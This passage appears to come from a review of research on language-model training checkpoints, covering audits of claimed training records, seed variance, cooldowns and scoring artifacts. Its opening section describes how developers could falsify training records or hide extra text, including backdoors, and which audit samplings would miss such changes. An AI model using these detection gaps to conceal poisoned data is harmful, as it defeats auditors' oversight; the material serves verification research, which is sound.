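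The auditor tests whether the model's memorisation fits the claimed order by using difference-in-differences to estimate how well the model memorised each text over an interval. If the claimed order is false, about half of the texts listed for the interval should have a higher estimate than the median training text. The probability that 65 or more out of 100 would do so by chance is about 0.2%.

Choi and colleagues tested their methods on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and three sizes of Pythia. Different kinds of falsification leave different signs:

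| False record | What the auditor can find |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from two runs joined together, to hide early training data | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints don't remember the text listed before it |
| Artificial checkpoints added to disguise the jump | The model shows no fresh memory of the text listed for those intervals |
| Text listed but never used | Too many of the listed texts improve no more than unseen text |
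| Extra text used but not listed | The weights may move unusually far, and retraining the interval gives different weights |

The memory tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the original run if the auditor samples 1% of the texts. They can't detect extra text, because the auditor doesn't know what to test for. Retraining can, but it takes too much computation to do for more than a few intervals. If a developer hid text in half of Pythia's 143 intervals, an auditor who retrained five at random would pick at least one of the affected intervals about 97% of the time. If the text was in only one interval, the chance would be 3.5%.

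Even retraining the right interval may not reveal a small addition, since reruns of honestly reported training also differ slightly. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. The memory tests also seem weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

Later systems address these gaps by recording more during training. In Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026), the developer's computers record a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, and repeat a random 1% of the steps to check them. This slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. In their experiments, the system almost always detected extra text when there was as much of it as earlier research had found was enough to plant a backdoor.

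In those experiments, the extra text was spread evenly over the run. Checking 1% of steps has a more than 99% chance of catching a change that affects 500 steps, but only about a 10% chance of catching one confined to ten steps. The faster version of the system also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the checking program, which runs on the developer's own machines.

Anyone can repeat OPEN-1B's training exactly, so an auditor does not need to allow for differences between reruns. By repeating a step, the auditor can detect any undeclared text in it, however short. Repeating the whole run on one GPU would take about three and a half years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check some of the steps. Any step not yet checked could still contain undeclared text.

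A complete check would prove that the declared data and code produced the model, but not that the data is harmless. A developer could put a backdoor in the declared text, and the auditor would still have to find it among hundreds of billions of tokens.

Checks that keep the data secret may establish even less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove a claim about a checkpoint without revealing its weights or training data. The certificate covers only the model's score on texts the auditor chooses, and the paper warns against treating it as a guarantee of the model's origin or safety.

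## What snapshots of one run cannot show

Researchers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a training run, even with closely spaced checkpoints and a correct record of batch order. They may misidentify the cause of a change, treat one run as typical, compare a half-trained model with a finished one, or mistake a jump on a graph for a sudden change in the model.

### Blaming the last interval

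Suppose a model acquires a skill once it has trained on 100 relevant documents, in any order, and ten such documents appear in every 1,000 steps of its shuffled training data. The model acquires the skill at step 10,000. A researcher searches the text from steps 9,000 to 10,000, finds ten relevant documents, and retrains from step 9,000 without them. The skill is now missing at step 10,000 because the model has trained on only 90 relevant documents, so it would be wrong to conclude that the ten removed documents alone taught it the skill.

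| Documents the researcher removes | Relevant documents read by step 10,000 | Step at which the skill appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10,000 |
| The ten in the last interval | 90 | 11,000 |
| The ten in the first interval | 90 | 11,000 |
| All 100 | 0 | 20,000 |

Removing either the first ten or the last ten delays the skill by 1,000 steps. A rerun that stops at step 10,000 can't show whether the skill is delayed or permanently lost.

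Real models also forget, which makes recent text more important. If the effect of each document shrinks by 5% per interval, the skill appears at step 14,000. Removing the latest ten documents then delays it by 2,000 steps, while removing the first ten delays it by 1,000. If the effect shrinks by 12% per interval, the combined effect of ten documents per interval never exceeds that of about 83 new documents, and the skill appears only when an interval happens to contain about 27 documents. In that case the researcher would be right to suspect the last interval.

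Several findings suggest that many changes in real models depend on accumulated training. High-influence examples for induction heads were spread evenly over the steps before and during the rise. EleutherAI's PolyPythias project repeated Pythia's training with different seeds. The researchers summarised the weights at every checkpoint with a few statistics and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The runs with 160 million parameters moved from one state to the next at around steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with a spread of at most about 1,600 steps. Each run had packed its documents into different sequences in a different order, so particular documents near those steps can't explain the timing. All the runs shared a learning-rate schedule, which may explain part of it.

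Baherwani and colleagues tested how much of an ability was already in place one checkpoint before it appeared. They ran a prompt through the first Pythia checkpoint that answered it correctly and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then gave the prompt to the previous checkpoint, which had answered wrongly, and forced its heads to use the recorded patterns without changing any weights. Forcing the patterns on the 16 heads with the largest effect recovered most of the missing probability. The earlier model could evidently use the right information once its heads attended to it, so it mainly lacked the attention patterns. The test favors that conclusion, because copying tasks depend mostly on attending to the right place and the team chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt.

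The best remedy is to remove the same number of relevant documents from several earlier intervals, one interval per rerun, and continue each rerun past the step where the skill originally appeared. If all the removals delay the skill by similar amounts, the last interval had no special role.

Removing early text takes a lot of retraining, and none of these reruns can reveal the effect of documents that the search missed.

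### One run is one draw

A single run also can't show whether a change would have happened at the same step, or at all, with another seed. PolyPythias makes it possible to check this by providing ten runs at each of five model sizes. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the contents of the batches.

Accuracy was generally similar across the ten runs of each size, but the runs often gave different answers to the same questions. EleutherAI measured agreement on individual multiple-choice questions with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time. The early peak probably occurred because all the models gave the same wrong default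 answer at first.

In two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, the loss spiked, accuracy fell suddenly, and the final scores were well below those of the other runs. A researcher who had only one of these two runs could easily have mistaken a training failure for a normal stage of learning. The statistics of their weights diverged from the usual pattern long before their scores fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final scores reliably.

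In June 2026, Baherwani and colleagues used the same 50 runs to study when particular abilities appear. One task was to repeat a string of digits from earlier in the prompt, and another was to work out that the person who receives something from John must be Mary. They counted an ability as present if the right token was the model's top choice at the final checkpoint, then searched for the step where this began.

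The same ability appeared at widely different steps in different runs. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the digits, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Most runs with models of about 100 million parameters never solved the task with John and Mary.

These results depend on the prompt as well as the seed. The team used a single prompt to date when most abilities appeared, because different prompts for the same task gave different dates even within one run. When they compared several copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, only seven of the ten runs solved them all. They attribute the variation between runs to the initial weights, but the batches also differed, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

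In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that runs can divide into successes and failures with little in between. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some runs solved the longer sums and others failed almost completely.

They found a similar split in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights 80 times, and trained each version on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most versions scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, one group stayed near 0% and the other reached at least 25%, the score for random guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around or above 25%. This experiment only retrained an existing model, and the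 groups differed mostly in whether they had learned the answer format.

Earlier studies found that learning is remarkably stable, but they measured it at a different level:

| What researchers compare | Agreement between runs of the same size |
|---|---|
| Average benchmark accuracy | Close, apart from the two failed runs |
| Broad phases of training | Same order, at similar steps |
| One token's score throughout training | Similar curves |
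| Answer to one multiple-choice question | κ of about 0.5 |
| Step at which a run first solves one prompt | Often very different, and some runs never do |

The results for single tokens and single prompts seem to conflict. Chang and colleagues found that a token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. But they compared a million tokens, from very common to very rare, so even a loose match can be closer than nearly all the others. Acquisition dates in different runs had a correlation of 0.84, which still leaves an uncertainty about half as large as the overall spread of dates. Their lenient dating rule also counts most tokens as learned long before the model would choose them, so a token could have nearly the same date in two runs that first produce the right answer at very different steps.

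Liu and colleagues found that skills emerged in a stable order across model sizes, but the timing of each skill could still differ greatly between seeds. Their Pythia checkpoints were about 7,000 steps apart and the skills varied widely in difficulty, so changing the seed could shift each skill by thousands of steps without changing that order much.

The remedy is to repeat the run and report how many runs learned the ability, along with the earliest and latest points in training at which they learned it. Even if all ten of ten runs learn an ability, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, compared with 95% after a single successful run.

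Repeating the whole run usually takes too much computation for larger models. Restarting from a middle checkpoint with the remaining text reshuffled takes less, but the new runs all share the same early training, so they can't show how much the outcome depended on the initial weights or the first batches.

### Why a checkpoint is not a finished smaller model

A checkpoint taken after 20 billion tokens of a longer run is usually a poor substitute for a model trained on only 20 billion tokens, because its learning rate is still much too high. Halfway through a Pythia run, the rate was more than half of its peak, whereas a run planned to end there would have lowered it to a tenth of the peak. At a high rate, batches keep pushing the weights back and forth around good values. Lowering the rate lets the weights settle, which improves the model's predictions even if the training text is no more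 useful than before.

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, compared the two kinds of model directly. They trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens with complete schedules, and took checkpoints at the same points from a 160-billion-token run. Before testing the models on maths problems, they fine-tuned each one on 100,000 examples:

| Model | Average on multiple-choice tests | Easiest maths problems solved at least once in 16 attempts |
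|---|---|---|
| Finished run, 20 billion tokens | 46.43% | 17.85% |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion | 46.07% | 11.44% |
| Finished run, 40 billion tokens | 49.38% | 17.96% |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion | 49.06% | 9.38% |

The gap is tiny on the multiple-choice tests and large on the maths problems. The finished runs perform almost the same at maths, but someone who had only the checkpoints might conclude that doubling pretraining made the model worse at it. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may account for some of the gap.

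Comparing two runs at the same step is safer if they share a learning-rate schedule. *ZEMA* (2026), which proposes a training algorithm, notes that its intermediate results differ from those of finished shorter runs, but that comparing algorithms at each checkpoint is still fair.

The learning rate can also distort a comparison between checkpoints of one run. In PolyPythias, representations of grammar and meaning changed fastest around the end of the warm-up and then more and more slowly, roughly following the learning rate. Smaller updates alone would slow the change, so the slowdown doesn't show that the model had settled on how to represent language. Wang and colleagues started measuring Pythia's weights at step 7,000, when the warm-up was over, but the learning rate kept falling.

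### Cooling down a checkpoint

The usual remedy is a cooldown, in which researchers restore a checkpoint with its optimizer state and train it further while lowering the learning rate almost to zero. This works best if the main run keeps a constant rate after its warm-up, because researchers can then branch off at any point without disturbing it. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), a billion-parameter model trained this way on 100 billion tokens averaged 46.2 on benchmarks, compared with 46.3 with a conventional schedule that lowered the rate gradually throughout training.

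Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe cooldowns at a much larger scale in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, which covers a family of open Japanese models. During the first phase of training the 8-billion-parameter model, they made cooldown branches that ended at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Each cooldown took 100,000 steps, or about 210 billion tokens, and test scores rose rapidly once it began.

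The second phase had a single cooldown, near the end. Scores rose sharply when it started at about 10 trillion tokens, especially on tests of reasoning and school maths. The learning rate had changed at that point, but the mixture of text had been the same since the phase began. Because that mixture contained many maths documents, somebody searching the text read at that point would have found some and could have mistaken them for the cause.

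Researchers disagree about whether they can skip the cooldown and correct the loss instead. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that cooling down lowered the loss by a constant 2.45%, and this correction held for models with up to 10 billion parameters. The models it studied generate text by gradually removing noise from a whole passage rather than predicting one token after another.

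In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) found no constant correction for ordinary language models. They cooled down models of up to 1.7 billion parameters at token counts from 6 billion to 300 billion. The gain from cooling down depended on the model's size, the amount of text, the learning rate and the batch size. It was generally larger with high learning rates and small batches, which fits the idea that a cooldown removes noise from the weights. The cooldowns took about 79% of the study's computation, which is a strong reason to avoid them.

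Even if a correction worked for the loss, it might not work for other measurements. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) found that one measure of how separately a model represents different concepts fell to between a third and a tenth of its previous value during the cooldown. Other settings changed at the same time, so the learning rate may not be the only cause.

A cooled-down branch also differs from the original checkpoint in the data it was trained on. If the cooldown takes up the last 20% of training, a branch that ends at 100 billion tokens started from the checkpoint at 80 billion. The starting point matters too. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) reports that starting a cooldown near a spike in the loss gave a markedly worse model.

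The cooldown can also affect later training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that lowering the learning rate leaves a model in a narrower region of low loss, and that models pretrained without a cooldown adapt better to fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the maths results in the table, where checkpoints whose learning rate had hardly dropped did worse after fine-tuning. The missing cooldown may therefore not fully explain that gap.

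A cooled-down branch is better for estimating what a model could have done if training had ended there, but the original checkpoints are better for tracing a change in the model back to particular text. The cooldown adds new text and changes the learning rate by a large amount, which makes the source of a change harder to identify.

### Jumps that come from the score or the graph

Scoring only complete answers, as mentioned earlier, can make steady progress look like a jump. A longer answer shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, and the model gives each right token a probability of *p* when the tokens before it are right. If the model draws its answer at random according to its probabilities, the chance of a completely correct answer is

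$$P(\text{all correct})=p^{10}$$

Now let *p* rise by the same amount at every checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each right token | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Chance of a completely correct answer | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 13.7% | 34.9% | 81.7% |

The exact-match score rises about 47 points between the last two checkpoints, more than in all the earlier intervals combined, although the model's prediction of each token improves no faster than before. The answer's average log-likelihood per token would show the earlier progress.

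Switching to a probability doesn't completely solve the problem. Suppose the right token has only one serious competitor, and its log-likelihood minus the competitor's rises steadily from −6 to 6. Its probability goes from 0.002 to 0.998, but about nine-tenths of that increase happens in the middle half of the steady rise. Baherwani and colleagues argue that emergence is real because the probability of the right token jumped between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints. Plotting the token's log-likelihood would be a stronger test, since a probability can look flat near zero while the log-likelihood is climbing.

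Zhao and colleagues' results are harder to explain as an effect of scoring. Their addition runs still fell into two groups when they replaced exact-match accuracy with the loss on each answer's worst-predicted token, which has no threshold. The retrained Qwen models also fell into two groups by their loss on exam questions, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001). These are differences between finished runs, so they show that some models learned the task and others didn't, but not how suddenly the successful ones learned it.

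Widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden and separate changes look simultaneous. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studied how BERT learns grammar and found that BERT's predictions from short and long stretches of context seemed to improve at the same time. In a modified run, the improvements came one after another. The paper acknowledges that the difference may be partly because the original run's checkpoints were farther apart at that stage.

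Researchers often plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, which also makes steady progress look like a late surge. Each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width, but a score that rises by the same amount at every step makes 90% of its gain during the last tenfold increase.

### Changes hidden under a smooth loss

Averaging can have the opposite effect and hide real jumps. Suppose a researcher tracks 1,000 test items. The loss on each item stays at 5 until it drops to 1 within a single interval, and ten items drop in each of 100 intervals. The average loss falls in a straight line, by 0.04 per interval, although no item improved gradually.

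Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to find such changes without deciding in advance which skill to look for. Plotting each item separately is a start, but one item may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. POLCA therefore also divides the change in each item's loss among different directions in the space of the model's weights:

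1. At each checkpoint, find the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, leaving out those already found.
2. For each item and direction, estimate how much the model's movement in that direction changed the item's loss.
3. Group the items whose losses changed at similar times in the same direction, and look for a skill they have in common.

For an item *x* and a direction *b*, the main part of the estimate is

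$$\Delta L_b(x)\approx\langle b,\nabla L(x,\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is how fast the item's loss rises as the weights move in that direction, and the second is how far they moved in it between the two checkpoints. If these are 2 and −0.1, the movement lowered the loss by 0.2. Movement in another direction might have raised it by 0.2, leaving the item's total loss unchanged. The full method adds a correction for curvature.

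Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the items by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position. Using POLCA, they also found the skill of carrying a digit to the next column, which the ordinary curves had not revealed. They found interpretable groups in a model trained on English text as well.

Their rule dates a breakthrough to the point where the curve bends most sharply. Every curve has such a point, even a curve of pure noise, so a date alone is weak evidence of a breakthrough. The groups are more convincing when their items clearly share a skill, as with carrying. The estimate also depends on the weights not moving too far between checkpoints, which may be a problem for public releases whose checkpoints are far apart.

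Pythia's weights also show signs of hidden changes. Wang and colleagues measured how well a model's recent updates predict its next ones, and found that the pattern changed at different times in the attention layers and the rest of the network. No single event in the loss curve corresponded to all of these changes.

Averaging over seeds can be as misleading as averaging over items. In the addition experiments, average accuracy rose fairly smoothly with model size because the share of successful runs grew, but individual runs were still mostly successes or failures. Similarly, if ten runs each learn a skill suddenly but at different steps, their average learning curve will look gradual.

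Plotting each run and each item separately is therefore worthwhile, as is adding checkpoints around any apparent jump. A jump that remains in both accuracy and log-likelihood is unlikely to come from the scoring or the averaging. It could still come from a change in the learning rate, and the jump alone doesn't show which text caused it.

### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Most of the evidence about seeds comes from models with at most 410 million parameters. The larger LLM-jp-4 model has 32 billion, almost 80 times as many, and was trained on about 40 times as much text as Pythia. Commercial models are often even larger, and nobody outside the companies can check how they developed.

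The best argument for using small models is that models of every size tested show similar general patterns of learning. EleutherAI compared how well each model represented seven kinds of linguistic information throughout training, and the curves for different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the curves rise early and then mostly level off, which produces a high correlation even if they differ in detail.

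The researchers also used states found in the weights of smaller models to explain the final scores of the ten 410-million-parameter runs. They assigned each run's checkpoints to these states and measured how long the run spent in each one. States from models with 31 million, 70 million or 160 million parameters accounted for at least 96% of the variation between the ten runs, but states from 14-million-parameter models accounted for only 18%. The fit used all ten runs, and the two failed runs contributed much of the variation, so the result mainly shows that small models can help to recognise a failed run.

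The exact step at which a small model learns something doesn't carry over to larger models. Larger models learn many abilities earlier and more reliably, so an ability that appears in three out of ten small runs might appear in every large one. Some late changes may also be peculiar to small models. In PolyPythias, accuracy on several tests fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest. PolyPythias connects this to earlier work suggesting that small models' representations are too narrow for their output layer. If that is the cause, the decline didn't come from particular text in the training data.

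The result of comparing two model sizes can even depend on how much pretraining the models have had. Qi and colleagues gave models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters the same additional maths training and fine-tuning, then scored the most common answer in 16 attempts at each maths problem. After 80 billion tokens of pretraining, the smaller model scored 14.1% and the larger 13.2%, so the extra size seemed to bring no benefit. After 160 billion tokens, the smaller model scored 14.2% and the larger 26.4%.

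Training in several stages also makes it harder to tell why a skill appeared. LLM-jp-4 first trained on 6.3 trillion tokens of broad text, then on 4.2 trillion with more maths and code. It then trained on 0.8 trillion tokens that included questions and answers, and on 0.4 trillion that taught the models to handle longer inputs, before fine-tuning. When the 8-billion-parameter model began its second phase, its developers changed the text, quadrupled the batch size and raised the learning rate again after the first cooldown. If a skill appeared just afterwards, its timing alone couldn't show which of the three changes caused it.

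Plotting such a model's checkpoints by training step gives a different picture from plotting them by tokens seen. Because the batch size changed, the first phase contained 86% of the 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining steps but only 60% of its pretraining tokens. The last checkpoint of a stage also may not be a finished model. *K2-V2* (2025) ended pretraining with a learning rate above zero because more stages were to follow.

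Researchers can avoid generalising from small models by experimenting on the large model itself. Before the second phase, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues trained eight branches from the 8-billion-parameter checkpoint at 3.8 trillion tokens, each for about 210 billion tokens. The branches used different combinations of five possible changes to the data. Only adding a large collection of rewritten maths pages had a clear benefit on one set of tests, and no change had a clear benefit on the other set.

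All eight branches started from the same checkpoint, so differences in early training can't explain the result. But eight runs were too few to separate the effect of each change from the effects of pairs of changes, so the team had to assume that the pair effects were small. The branches together used about 1.7 trillion tokens, equal to 16% of the model's pretraining, and tested only broad categories of text. Testing individual documents this way would take far more runs.
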